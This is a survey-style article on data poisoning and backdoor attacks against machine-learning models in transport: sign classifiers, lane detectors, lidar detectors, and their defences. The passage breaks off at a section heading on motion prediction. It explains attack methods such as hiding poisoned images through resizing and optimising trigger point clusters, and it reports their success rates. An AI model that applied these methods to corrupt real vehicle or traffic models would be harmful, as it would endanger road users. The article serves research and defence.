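# Data poisoning and backdoors in intelligent transportation systems: where they occur and how rare they are

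## Transport systems that learn from data, and how their training can be corrupted

An intelligent transportation system (ITS) consists of vehicles, roadside equipment and traffic services that use data to sense, communicate and make decisions. Examples include robotaxis, cameras that count cars at junctions, and the services behind phone navigation apps. *Data Poisoning Attacks in Intelligent Transportation Systems*, by Wang, Wang and Ban, divides the field into road users, infrastructure and the communication between them. Engineers call this communication V2X ("vehicle-to-everything"). It consists of messages between vehicles and other vehicles, roadside units, networks or pedestrians.

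Many of these systems now depend on machine learning. Engineers collect examples instead of writing a rule for every situation, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output) until its outputs fit the examples. Data poisoning means deliberately altering the data used to train or refit a model in order to change what it learns. Transport equipment that does not learn, such as a traffic signal on a fixed timetable, has no training data to poison, so a saboteur would have to change the timetable itself.

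### What the models learn, and from whose data

Perception models use camera images, radar returns and laser scans (lidar) to identify which objects are present, where the lanes run, and what the signs and lights show. They learn mostly from recordings paired with the right answers, called labels. The robotaxi company Waymo gets its recordings largely from its own cars. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), automatic labelling software categorises the recordings before the company retrains its models.

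Footage that Waymo's own cars did not record also helps shape how its robotaxis behave. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a perception component that is a vision-language model, a network that handles images and text together. Waymo trained it using Google's general-purpose model Gemini and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on driving data. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) explains that the company's simulator builds on Genie 3, a model that had already learned from an extremely large collection of videos.

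New perception networks can reach the road quickly. Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), steers and brakes while an attentive driver supervises. Tessie's *Version 2026.2.9* (2026), a copy of the release notes for Tesla's software of 28 February 2026, lists an upgraded vision encoder, the network that converts camera images into features for the rest of the system. Tesla North's *Tesla FSD 14.3 Launches with 2026.2.9.6 Update* (2026) reported another new vision encoder in early April, less than six weeks later. Release notes only date a network's arrival in cars and give little indication of when its training data was collected.

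After a vehicle locates a cyclist, it has to predict where the cyclist will go and choose its own path. Models for motion prediction and planning learn from recordings of what road users did next and how a good driver responded. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dossier supporting an application for European approval, describes a network at the core of the system that imitates high-quality human driving and is trained on clips that include rare and critical situations. Tesla owners have driven more than 6.5 billion miles with the system active, though the share of that driving used in training may be tiny.

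Waymo's planner learns from more varied sources. The company once relied heavily on recordings of manual driving, but its driverless mileage now far exceeds them. A separate model, the Critic, flags poor driving in the logs, and Waymo generates improved alternatives as new training data. Waymo also trains the planner in simulation by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives rewards or penalties. It releases a new version only after simulation tests and a safety review. Waymo describes this cycle as continuous, and it uses feedback from riders and local communities to help decide which events to examine more closely.

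Traffic state estimation and prediction means inferring or forecasting flow, speed, queues or travel times from sensor readings. The readings come from detectors in the road, roadside cameras, Bluetooth and Wi-Fi receivers that register passing devices, and the phones of people using navigation apps. These devices belong to road authorities, companies and the public. A forecasting model typically trains on past readings, learning to use one period, such as an hour, to predict what the sensors showed next. The later readings serve as labels, so nobody has to label the data by hand. An attacker who controls a detector for long enough therefore controls some of the training inputs and some of the labels.

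Traffic control systems are less likely than traffic forecasters to learn from data. Many adaptive signals compute their timing plans from the vehicles arriving now and don't learn from past traffic. Others use reinforcement learning to learn a policy, a rule for choosing the next signal phase. Neither forecasters nor controllers have a standard retraining schedule. A city might fit a forecaster once and leave it for years, or refit it every night because roadworks and school holidays keep changing the traffic.

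Any of these models can also learn from data pooled across many vehicles. The simple way is to gather all the data in one place. TTNews, a transport trade outlet, reported that the chip maker Nvidia and the ride-hailing company Uber had joined up to collect millions of hours of robotaxi driving data for training and validating driverless models. The other way is federated learning, in which each vehicle trains on its own data and sends only a parameter update to a server. The server combines the updates into a shared model and sends it back, and retraining consists of a series of these rounds. Raw recordings stay on the vehicle, which helps privacy but prevents the server from inspecting them. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, note that a malicious participant can poison such a model without direct access to the shared version, and that this makes detection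 and accountability harder.

### Kinds of attack

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, illustrate the main kinds of poisoning with a classifier that distinguishes stop signs from speed-limit signs. In availability poisoning, the attacker tries to make the model perform worse overall. Bad training examples shift the boundary between the two classes, so the classifier mistakes ordinary stop signs for speed-limit signs. An operator who keeps measuring accuracy has a good chance of noticing.

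In targeted poisoning, the attacker manipulates the training data so that the model gets one or a few chosen inputs wrong, such as the stop sign at a certain junction, but works normally on almost all others. The attacker doesn't need to alter the sign itself.

A backdoor is a behaviour planted during training that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The trigger can be a pattern, an object, a manoeuvre or a condition. For example, a backdoored classifier might read stop signs correctly except when they carry a small yellow square. BadNets, the 2017 work that introduced the idea, included a traffic-sign detector. According to the US standards institute, NIST (2025), backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both the training data and the data at the time of use. In traffic, this usually means that someone has to put the trigger on the road, though a trigger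 such as heavy rain would occur naturally.

Attackers can corrupt training in several ways. In label flipping, they change an image's label but not the image. In a clean-label attack, they alter the image slightly and keep its correct label, which helps the attack get past people or independent software checking the labels. In federated learning, they can also use model poisoning, which means sending the server a harmful parameter update instead of tampering with the data.

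Two other kinds of attack can cause harm without corrupting a model's training. An evasion attack alters the input to a trained model so that it errs, but leaves the model itself unchanged. False data injection feeds false live readings or messages to a system, whether or not the system learns from them. The two overlap, but evasion exploits a flaw in the model, for example by making it misread a sign that still says stop. Under false data injection, a model that works perfectly may still reach a bad decision, for example because a detector has reported forty cars that do not exist. Wang and colleagues call all of these attacks data poisoning, admitting to "a little abuse of the terminology", while NIST uses "poisoning" only for attacks during training.

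### The attacker's problem in mathematical form

Poisoning has an awkward structure, because the attacker does not set the model's parameters directly. The attacker changes the data, and then somebody else's training algorithm does what it always does. Cinà and colleagues write this as a problem with two levels, one nested inside the other. In slightly simplified notation:

Attacker: choose δ from Δ to maximise L(V, θ\*)

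Learner: θ\* = the θ that minimises ℒ(D ∪ P(δ), θ)

D is the clean training data, and P(δ) is the set of samples the attacker controls, after the change δ has been applied to them. The sign ∪ joins the two sets. Δ is the set of changes the attacker is able to make. It might, for example, allow no pixel to change by more than a small amount, or no vehicle count by more than a tenth. The model's parameters are θ, and θ\* are the ones that training settles on. ℒ is the training loss, which grows as the model fits its training data worse and may include a penalty that keeps the parameters from becoming extreme. L is the loss the attacker uses to score the result, and V is a set of clean examples kept out of training. Training minimises error on the data it is given, including the attacker's samples, and the attacker wants the resulting model to perform as badly as possible on V.

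As it stands, this describes availability poisoning. For a backdoor the attacker's line changes and the learner's line does not:

Attacker: choose δ from Δ to minimise L(V, θ\*) + L(V_t, θ\*)

V_t is a set of held-out examples to which the attacker has added the trigger t, paired with the outputs the attacker wants. The term with V keeps the model performing well on clean data, so that nobody suspects it. The term with V_t rewards the planted behaviour. Targeted poisoning has the same form, except that V_t holds the chosen victim inputs with no trigger added. Wang and colleagues put a minus sign before the second term, which makes sense if the triggered examples keep their true labels, since the attacker then gains from any error. The plus sign applies when the attacker wants one specific error, such as "speed limit 50".

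Solving the problem exactly takes a lot of computation, because each candidate δ leads to a different θ\* and the attacker has to retrain the model to get that candidate's true score. In practice, attackers approximate. They may train a surrogate model in place of the victim's, compute the poison on it and hope that the poison also works on the victim's model. In their 2022 survey, Cinà and colleagues still considered it unclear whether availability poisoning could seriously subvert deep neural networks in practical settings, partly because the known methods needed control over a large part of the training data.

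Backdoors often take much less computation, because the attacker can skip the optimisation. The attacker only has to pick a trigger, add it to some training examples and relabel them. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, did this to face recognition models, assuming an attacker who knew neither the model nor the rest of the training data. Around 50 poisoned samples in a training set of roughly 600,000, less than one in ten thousand, made the attack work more than 90% of the time.

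The limits in Δ nearly disappear if the victim outsources all of the training to a firm that is itself the attacker. The victim's own acceptance test on clean data is the only remaining check. A backdoored model can pass this test, although a model with generally poor accuracy would fail it.

### Measuring success: an invented example

Researchers usually report three numbers. The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that the attacker controls or alters. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that the poisoned model gets right. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants.

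In a hypothetical example, a company trains a classifier on 10,000 photographs of five kinds of road sign, 2,000 of each. One kind is a speed limit of 50. An attacker pastes a small yellow square on 300 photographs of the other signs and relabels them "50". The poisoning rate is 300 out of 10,000, or 3%. The company tests its model on 1,000 new photographs, 200 of each sign. To measure the backdoor, a tester adds the yellow square to the 800 test photographs that do not show a 50 sign and counts how many the model classifies as 50. For comparison, the table includes a cruder attack that only gives 300 photographs random wrong labels.

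| Training data (all figures invented) | Clean accuracy | Squared signs read as "50" |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 960 of 1,000 (96.0%) | 8 of 800 (1%) |
| 300 random wrong labels | 938 of 1,000 (93.8%) | 9 of 800 (1.1%) |
| 300 signs with a square, relabelled "50" | 955 of 1,000 (95.5%) | 744 of 800 (93%) |

With the backdoor, the company's model gives five fewer correct answers per thousand, a drop that looks like ordinary variation between training runs. The backdoor's attack success rate is 93%. The random labels do more visible harm but give the attacker no control over which errors the model makes.

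The success rate has to exclude the 200 genuine 50 signs, because the model would read nearly all of them as 50 with or without a backdoor. If they were included and the model read 196 of them correctly, the rate would rise to 94%. The distortion would be serious if the target class filled half the test set. The 1% in the top row also matters because it shows how often the square produces the attacker's answer when there is no backdoor.

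The invented figures are in line with measured ones. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, trained three simple kinds of classifier on small greyscale images of handwritten digits and of clothing, and poisoned 5, 10 or 20% of the training images. At 5%, label flipping lowered the accuracy of logistic regression on the digits from 90.05% to 87.65%. A backdoor at the same rate left accuracy at 90.1% and succeeded 98.6% of the time. Across every model, dataset and poisoning rate, the backdoor succeeded at least 96.7% of the time. Label flipping was less reliable and barely affected the random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

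The trigger in these tests was a white square that was always in the same corner of a 28-by-28-pixel image. A sticker on a real sign changes in size, angle and brightness in the camera's view as the car approaches, so a high success rate on stored images is weak evidence that the attack would work on the road.

The three numbers also need some adapting for transport. A traffic forecaster outputs a speed or a flow, not a class, so "success" depends on a threshold the researcher picks, such as a forecast at least 20 km/h too low. Clean accuracy becomes average forecast error. All three numbers describe the output of one model, but a car that misreads a sign may still have a map, other sensors and a separate check on its planned path. Waymo, for example, runs an onboard layer that verifies each trajectory. Researchers need a system-level evaluation, which tests the whole vehicle or traffic system,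 to learn whether the attack changes how the car drives or how the traffic flows.

### Telling poisoning from its neighbours

Real attacks are harder to classify than the definitions suggest, mostly because many transport systems record their inputs and may learn from them later. In most cases, an attack is poisoning if its effect persists in the model's parameters after the attacker stops. It is evasion or false data injection if the system recovers once the false input ends, with its parameters unchanged.

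The effect persists if the model, given honest inputs or inputs containing the trigger, behaves differently than it would have after honest training. It need not be permanent, since retraining on clean data may remove it.

A sticker on a stop sign that makes a car's classifier see a speed limit could be an evasion attack or the trigger of a backdoor. Removing the sticker restores the correct reading in both cases, but a backdoor remains in the model's parameters because the attacker planted it earlier by poisoning the training data. An investigator could tell the two apart by showing the sticker to a similar model trained without the suspect data, though if the sticker fools both models, the test is inconclusive. An evasion attack can also turn into poisoning, perhaps without anyone intending it. This happens if passing cars photograph the sign, the labelling software makes the same mistake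 as the classifier, and enough of the mislabelled pictures enter the next training set to change the next model.

Satellite-navigation spoofing is harder to classify. Here the attacker broadcasts false positioning signals, often with an error that grows slowly so as not to raise an alarm. Many vehicles feed satellite positions into a filter, a program that keeps a running estimate of where the vehicle is. The filter predicts the next position from motion sensors and then corrects the prediction with each new satellite reading. Wang and colleagues write this as

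θₜ = M([θₜ₋₁, θₜ₋₂, …], D_GPS, D_IMU)

where M is the filter, D_GPS the satellite data and D_IMU the data from the motion sensors. The symbol θ, which stood for learned parameters in the poisoning problem, now stands for the vehicle's position at time t. The shared notation makes spoofing look like poisoning, and it is true that an error in one position carries over into the next. But a position is a passing state. When the spoofing ends, genuine signals pull the estimate back, and the rule by which the filter combines its sensors has not changed. This is false data injection. A filter that also re-estimates its own calibration and stores it for the next trip would come closer to the line, because the attacker could then leave something behind in the settings.

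Fake reports to a live traffic map usually don't corrupt the training of a model. In a Sybil attack, which uses many false identities, an attacker invents a crowd of slow-moving phones, the map shows a jam on an empty road, and drivers turn off to avoid it. The damage can be considerable, but the jam vanishes when the phones do. If the service keeps the reports and later uses them to fit a model of typical travel times, however, the invented jam becomes part of the training data, and the model may go on predicting delays there on quiet mornings.

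A stored map is a different kind of borderline case. False observations may lead a mapping system to record a lane closure that does not exist. The entry remains after the attacker has gone, but an operator can delete it from the database without retraining a model. By the test, the entry is corrupted data, and it becomes poisoning only if a model learns from it.

An attacker can poison a forecaster without breaking into its training system if the operator refits it every night on the day's sensor logs. False readings from a few detectors enter the logs and then the training data, which changes the forecaster's parameters. The next day, its forecasts can be wrong even if every detector is reporting correctly. The same readings also distort the live forecasts on the day they are sent, which is false data injection. NIST describes a similar risk in industrial plants, where operators often retrain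 their attack detectors on data from normal operation because the plant's signals drift over time. An attacker who feeds in suitable signals during the retraining period can train the detector to ignore a real attack later.

How long the damage lasts depends on how the operator retrains the model. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the forecaster is trained from scratch each night on the last 28 days of data from 200 detectors, and that an attacker falsifies 5 of them for a week. The poisoning rate peaks at 5/200 times 7/28, or about 0.6%. The last false reading leaves the training data four weeks after the attacker stops, and the next model is clean. If the operator instead starts each night from the previous day's parameters and only adjusts them, the effect fades as new data overwrite it, with no fixed date by which it is gone.

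## Attacks on road-scene perception: signs, lanes, objects and laser scans

Backdoor research has involved traffic signs from the start. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considered a customer who outsources all training to a dishonest trainer and can only test the finished network on clean images.

Gu and colleagues acted as a dishonest trainer, using a US dataset of 8,612 road images. Their network, Faster R-CNN, finds regions of an image that may contain a sign and then classifies each as a stop sign, a speed-limit sign, a warning sign or no sign. They tried three triggers: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. Each was about the size of a Post-it note and sat at the bottom of the sign. They digitally pasted the trigger onto stop signs in the training images, scaled it in proportion to the sign, and changed the label to "speed limit". They do not give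 a poisoning rate for the signs.

An honestly trained network classified 90.0% of clean signs correctly. The networks backdoored with the square, bomb and flower triggers classified 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2% of clean signs correctly, and misclassified 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of triggered stop signs as speed limits. Accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs fell more sharply than overall accuracy, from 88.3% to 82.9% with the square and to 76.3% with the bomb. A customer who checked each kind of sign separately would have had good reason to question the bomb version.

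In another version of the attack, the yellow square made the network give any sign a random wrong label. The backdoored network correctly classified only 1.3% of signs with the square, compared with 82.0% for a network without the backdoor, so the sticker causes some errors by itself, but far fewer. Specially patterned stickers can also make a network without a backdoor misclassify signs, but a backdoor lets the attacker choose an ordinary-looking object as the trigger.

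Gu and colleagues also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This shows that a backdoor trained with stickers pasted into images can respond to a real one, but a single photograph doesn't establish how often that would happen on the road.

The backdoor partly survived retraining on another country's signs. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored US network, kept the layers that extract visual features, and retrained the final layers on clean Swedish signs. The new network classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs correctly but only 61.6% of those with the trigger. A Swedish network built from a clean US network scored 72.7% and 70.2%. The researchers could strengthen the attack by multiplying the input weights of neurons in the US network that responded only when the trigger was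 present. With a factor of 20, accuracy dropped to 45.1% on triggered signs and 68.3% on clean ones. After retraining, the attacker no longer chooses which mistake the network makes, but anyone who builds on a downloaded network could inherit the weakness.

Sign recognition is a transport task, since a car that misreads a stop sign may fail to stop. It is also ordinary image classification, in which a model gives each picture one label from a fixed list. Sign datasets are therefore convenient for researchers who study backdoors in general, which helps explain why signs are the largest part of this literature. It also means that much of this work is only partly about transport. Cao, Zou and colleagues (2022), in *Emerging Threats in Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving*, argue that an attack on a self-driving system has to work in the physical world, keep working as weather, light, distance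 and angle change, and survive the combination of several sensors. Experiments on stored pictures of signs do not test any of these requirements.

### VillainNet: a backdoor in one part of an adaptable network

A more recent attack on sign classifiers attracted press coverage about hijacked taxis. *VillainNet* (Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues, 2025), presented at the computer security conference CCS, studied "supernets", each of which is one large set of parameters containing up to 10¹⁹ overlapping smaller networks, or subnetworks. A device picks one subnetwork at run time to suit the conditions. A car might use a large, slow and accurate subnetwork when driving slowly through a storm, and a small, fast one in sunshine.

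The subnetworks share parameters, so when the researchers poisoned a whole supernet in the usual way, nearly every subnetwork gave the attacker's answer. A tester could have found the backdoor by examining almost any one of them. Even when the researchers trained only one subnetwork on the poisoned images, the backdoor spread to many others.

VillainNet confines the backdoor by changing what the training minimises. At each step, the attacker runs the target subnetwork and some randomly chosen other subnetworks on the same triggered images. For each of the others, the quantity to minimise is

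δ · L_r + p₁ · L_p

L_p is the target subnetwork's loss against the attacker's label, and L_r is the other subnetwork's loss against the correct label. The number δ, which ranges from 0 to 1, measures how different the two subnetworks are, for example in how much computation they need. Training therefore pushes a subnetwork harder to ignore the trigger the more it differs from the target. The weight p₁, which the researchers set to 3, controls how much emphasis training puts on the target's backdoor.

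This attacker has to control the supernet's training, not just add a few bad examples, and has to know the supernet's design and the rule by which the device picks subnetworks. Oygenblik and colleagues suggest that the attacker could publish a pretrained supernet, work inside the company, or infect its training servers.

The researchers tested two supernets on two public datasets: the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark and CIFAR-10, a general set of small images of animals and vehicles. The procedure differed only in the colour of the trigger, which illustrates how little of the method is specific to traffic. With a red square on 10% of the sign images, the target subnetwork gave the attacker's label for 75.0% to 99.6% of triggered signs, depending on the supernet and the target. Its accuracy on clean images was 94 to 96%. When three reference subnetworks were not the target, the trigger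 usually worked on them less than 5% of the time, and never more than 17%.

To estimate how hard the backdoor would be to find, the researchers sampled 1,000 subnetworks from each of twelve poisoned versions of one supernet. About one subnetwork in thirty showed a noticeable backdoor. A defender drawing subnetworks at random would have needed 66 draws on average to find one, and between 15 and 250 depending on the version. A few versions with well-hidden backdoors raise that average. The researchers identified the backdoored subnetworks by using the trigger to measure the attack's success, whereas a real defender would have to run a detection tool on each subnetwork without knowing what the trigger looks like. Testing 250 subnetworks this way would take a lot of computation but is still possible.

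The hijacking story came from a January 2026 Georgia Tech press release, *Researchers Warn AI ‘Blind Spot’ Could Allow Attackers to Hijack Self-Driving Vehicles*, which warned that the flaw could affect any autonomous vehicle that runs on AI. It described a scenario in which rain triggers the backdoor in a driverless taxi, and hackers then hold the passengers hostage and threaten to crash. El Periódico's *Un “punto ciego” de la IA podría permitir a ciberdelincuentes secuestrar vehículos* gave much the same account, with the occupants at the attacker's mercy in the most extreme case.

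The experiments used models that classified stored images, without a car or a production system, and did not test rain. Mislabelling a sign does not amount to remote control of a taxi. In the design that Oygenblik and colleagues tested, the weather could decide which subnetwork is active, but the camera would still need to detect a red square. The 99% success rate in the press release is close to the best result, and the attack concerns only vehicles that use a supernet. The researchers list the gap between supernet experiments and real-world attacks as a limitation.

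### Objects that vanish, appear or change class

An object detector returns a box, a class and a confidence score for each object it finds, so an attacker can corrupt more than a single label. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *6DAttack*, summarise four attacks that Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022 as BadDet. In object generation, the trigger makes the detector report an object that isn't there. In object disappearance, the trigger makes it miss a real one. Regional misclassification changes the class of an object near the trigger, and global misclassification changes the class of every object in the image. The attacker plants these behaviours by adding, deleting or relabelling boxes in the annotations of the poisoned images.

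A phantom object might make a car brake unnecessarily. Failing to detect a pedestrian is more obviously dangerous, because the car could hit them. But cars usually track objects over several frames, so the trigger would probably have to work repeatedly to have either effect.

Segmentation models label each pixel of an image as road, car, pedestrian or another class. Guo and colleagues describe a 2023 attack by Lan and colleagues in which the trigger lies outside the objects it affects. For example, a pattern on a wall might make the model mislabel the pixels of every pedestrian in view. The attacker does not need to attach anything to the pedestrians.

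### Lane detection and the test-vehicle experiments

A lane detector outputs a series of points for each lane boundary, so an attacker cannot simply swap one class for another. In *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2022), Han, Yang and colleagues designed what they describe as the first backdoor for such a system. They assume the attacker is a data vendor or annotation company that can slip a small number of images into the training set but does not control the training or know which type of lane detector the customer will use.

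The trigger is two traffic cones placed close together in the next lane, near the boundary, one upright and one on its side. Cones look natural on a road, but the researchers found no such arrangement in the common driving datasets they inspected, so the backdoor should rarely activate by accident. In the simpler version of the attack, they pasted the cones into training images and redrew the lane boundary to lead the wrong way.

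Somebody checking the annotations could notice this. Han and colleagues therefore developed another version that hides the poison until the training software shrinks the images to a standard size. Shrinking combines or discards pixels, and an attacker who knows the method can alter a large image so slightly that it looks unchanged, yet turns into a different picture when it shrinks. Take a photograph s₀ of a right-hand bend, and a photograph s₁ of a left-hand bend to which the attacker has added the cones. The attacker looks for an altered image s₀\* that solves

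minimise ‖s₀\* − s₀‖ + ‖scale(s₀\*) − s₁‖

The vertical bars denote the difference between two images. The altered image has to resemble the right-hand bend at full size and the left-hand bend with cones after shrinking. A human checker therefore sees a correctly annotated right-hand bend with no cones, while the network trains on a left-hand bend with cones that is annotated as a right-hand bend. The attacker needs to know the shrinking method, but this is a small obstacle. Of 21 open-source models for TuSimple, a public lane-detection challenge, 20 used one of two common methods, and the attacker can prepare poisoned images for both.

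Han and colleagues trained four types of lane detector on TuSimple's 3,626 training images, after poisoning 20 to 100 of them (0.6 to 2.8%). They measured error as the angle between the vehicle's correct direction and the direction implied by the detected lanes. On 50 test images with the cones, unpoisoned models were off by 0.8 to 3.1 degrees. Models trained on the redrawn boundaries were off by 18.5 to 25.7 degrees on average, and the error was almost as large with 20 poisoned images as with 100. The resizing attack produced errors of 21.3 to 34.9 degrees. The backdoor made practically no difference on clean images. The paper's headline success rate of about 96% is harder to interpret, because the detailed results are in degrees and the rate would depend on how large an error counts as a success.

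The researchers then tried the attack in a car park and on an ordinary road with two vehicles, a small unmanned ground vehicle made by Weston and a Baidu Apollo D-Kit, which is built for developers of self-driving software. In one run, the small vehicle mistook a right-hand bend for a left-hand one, turned left and hit roadside trees. This is much closer to a system-level evaluation than the sign experiments were, because the wrong output changed where a vehicle went. It is still a demonstration, since Han and colleagues present the trials through pictures and videos and give no success rate over repeated runs. A car that compared its lane detections with a map also might not have followed them.

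A trigger with an exact shape and position may fail in practice because its appearance changes with the viewing angle, the weather and the light. *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a trigger with no fixed shape. Mud spots of various forms, on the road or on the camera lens, can set off the backdoor. In the paper's tests, it beat the success rate of earlier attacks by 25.15% on average. This backdoor is probably harder to keep secret, though, because real mud is common and seems more likely than a rare arrangement of cones to set it off during ordinary test drives.

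Backdoors also tend to succeed less often in tests with real objects. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) reports tests with real cones at four closed-road sites, by day and by night. The backdoor worked on 57% of 100 images, less than in the digital tests. The researchers attribute the lower rate to the detector not having trained on images from those sites. Attackers who poison a dataset will often face the same problem, because they cannot know exactly where cars trained on it will drive. When the researchers added artificial rain, blur or obstructions to the images, the success rate fell to between 45% and 49%. They call these drops slight, although rain removed about a fifth of the successes.

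### Laser scans

Lidar produces a cloud of points marking where laser pulses hit something, and detectors use this cloud to draw three-dimensional boxes around cars, cyclists and pedestrians. *Mirage* (Parsons and Li, 2026) reviews earlier backdoors for these detectors. In the earliest, the attacker added an object-shaped trigger to a small share of the training scenes and changed the annotations of the affected objects. The attack also worked with a physical object. BadLiDet instead adds small disturbances to the raw points. It does not depend on a particular trigger shape, and it succeeded against several detector designs. MOBA relies on materials that reflect laser light distinctively.

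These attacks either make objects disappear or distort their bounding boxes, and all of them require the attacker to change annotations. Parsons and Li consider that unrealistic where a company reviews its labels or does the labelling in-house. Another attack, BadMDA, does not change the annotations, but its attacker is a vehicle that shares processed sensor data with others over V2X and has partial knowledge of the internals of the victim's network.

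Parsons and Li studied how much a weaker attacker could do by influencing only what a data-collecting vehicle scans. Their trigger is a cluster of 250 points. To design it, they trained a stand-in detector to recognise cars, froze its parameters, and gradually moved the points until the detector confidently reported a car wherever the cluster was. They then attached the cluster to cars in 16 of 3,260 training scans from KITTI, a standard driving dataset, for a poisoning rate of 0.5%. The label "car" remained correct in every scan. The attack is meant to make the victim's detector treat the cluster as a sign of a car, so that the attacker can later attach it to a person.

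In the main test, the trigger made a detector called PointPillars report 63% of pedestrians and 83% of cyclists as cars, or 73% on average. The detector missed nearly all the others, so the attack disrupted 99% of its targets. When Parsons and Li poisoned the training data in the same way with a random cluster of the same size, the detector reported cars in 42% of cases, and the attack disrupted every target. Careful design made the detector more likely to report a car, but almost any large cluster of extra points was enough to stop it from recognizing the pedestrian. Measuring how much of this effect comes from the poisoning would require attaching the same clusters to pedestrians and testing a detector trained on clean data.

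The attack was also easier to notice than the sign and lane backdoors. Mean average precision, a standard score for detectors, fell by 6.1 points on clean scans, to 57.5. Sixteen altered scans seem too few to cause such a large drop, and the extra round of training may account for part of it. Against a different detector, SECOND, Parsons and Li raised the poisoning rate to 10% and loosened the criteria for success. The random cluster then succeeded more often than the designed one, at 56.5% against 47.5%. When they counted only detections with a confidence of at least 0.5, the designed cluster did better, at 25.5% against 8.0%.

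Parsons and Li tested the attack only in software, by adding the points to recorded scans, and left open whether it would work with a real object. There are reasons to doubt that it would. The cluster starts out as a ball two metres across, which is larger than the pedestrian who would have to carry it. A real object would also block the laser from reaching whatever is behind it. It would return fewer points when farther away, whereas the simulated trigger adds 1,000 points (four slightly shifted copies of the 250) at any distance.

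Many vehicles combine lidar with cameras, which gives some protection against simple camera triggers. *BadFusion* (2024) reports that existing backdoors for camera images fail against such combined detectors because only scattered pieces of the trigger survive the combination, and these pieces differ from one image to the next. Its attack uses a camera trigger designed to leave more usable and consistent traces. The trigger can resize the boxes the detector draws around objects, or make the detector miss them, without any change to the laser scan. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, lists the fragility of combined perception as one of the field's overlooked challenges.

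The table compares the four attacks with the most detailed results. The success figures measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the attacks. Attackers who control less of the training do not necessarily poison more data, and only the lane attack moved a vehicle.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | Poisoning rate | Effect of the trigger | Performance on clean data | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
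| Signs, Gu and colleagues | The whole training process | Not given | 90–94% of stop signs become speed limits | 87–90% accuracy, against 90% | None |
| Signs, Oygenblik and colleagues | The training process, plus knowledge of how the device picks subnetworks | 10% | 75–99.6% of signs get the attacker's label | 94–96% accuracy, against about 96% | None |
| Lanes, Han and colleagues (redrawn boundaries) | Some images and their annotations | 0.6–2.8% | Direction wrong by 18.5–25.7° on average | Almost unchanged | Two test vehicles |
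| Lidar, Parsons and Li (PointPillars) | Some scans, but no annotations | 0.5% | 73% of pedestrians and cyclists become cars | Precision down 6.1 points | None |

### Defences for perception models

Several well-known defences against backdoors work only on classifiers. Neural Cleanse reconstructs the pattern that would push inputs into each class and flags a possible backdoor if one class is unusual. STRIP overlays clean images on a suspicious input and checks whether the predicted class stays unusually stable. Both can in principle protect a sign classifier, but Han and colleagues could not apply either to their lane detectors, which have no classes to check.

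They tested two other defences. Fine-pruning removes mostly inactive neurons, because a backdoor often relies on neurons that stay inactive until the trigger appears, like the ones Gu and colleagues found in their sign network. It then retrains the network a little. On the lane detector, removing a few neurons left the backdoor working, and removing more neurons hurt performance on both clean and triggered images. Median filtering, which smooths an image to undo hidden changes, did not stop the resizing attack either, and the cones remained in the restored image.

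Other checks might work better against that attack. Han and colleagues suggest randomly cropping or rotating images before shrinking them, or comparing each image before and after shrinking, but they did not test these ideas. A person who looked at the shrunken images could also spot the wrong annotations, although annotation companies normally inspect the originals.

Chan and colleagues proposed a defence, Detector Cleanse, along with their attacks on object detectors. It checks images while the detector is running and flags those that probably contain a trigger, using entropy, a measure of how uncertain the predictions are. Further training on clean data is simpler, but evidence from a related task suggests that it may not remove a backdoor. Guo and colleagues planted a backdoor in models that estimate the position and orientation of objects, mostly household ones, and then retrained a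 backdoored model on additional clean data. The trigger still caused an error, but in a different direction.

Lidar detectors seem to have no backdoor defence of their own. PointCRT, the only point-cloud defence that Parsons and Li mention, flags poisoned classifiers by testing how consistently they handle corrupted inputs. It would need adapting for detectors, which have to search a whole street scene rather than label a single object. Checking annotations would not expose *Mirage*, because the annotations are correct. A defender might instead search the training scans for the same odd cluster of points on several cars. This could work against a trigger that the attacker copies exactly from scan to scan, as in the simulation, but a real object would look different from every distance and angle.

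## Attacks on motion prediction, planning and end-to-end driving

The lane-detection backdoor moved a test vehicle because the driving software followed the wrong lane. Attackers can also target models that forecast where other road users will go, models that choose the car's path, and "end-to-end" models that turn sensor data directly into steering and speed.

These models have no wrong class for an attacker to aim at. A path can be wrong by any amount, so researchers have to decide how large an error counts as success. Many use the average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between two paths over T time steps:

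ADE = (1/T) · Σ √((x̂ₜ − xₜ)² + (ŷₜ − yₜ)²)

Here (x̂ₜ, ŷₜ) is the predicted position at time t and (xₜ, yₜ) is the true one. The final displacement error (FDE) is the distance between them at the last step only. Distance is a rough measure of danger, because a forecast that is one metre too far ahead may not matter, while a forecast that is one metre too far to the side can put a car in the next lane. Some researchers therefore count failed journeys, or cases in which the model plans to drive on when it should give way.

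The results also depend on whether the test is open-loop or closed-loop. In an open-loop test, researchers show the model recorded scenes and compare its output with a reference. In a closed-loop test, the model's output moves a real or simulated car, which changes what the sensors detect next. Small errors can then build up, or the model can correct them. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark that measures how well a model completes long drives in a simulator and responds to changes around it.

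### A billboard that steers a simulated car

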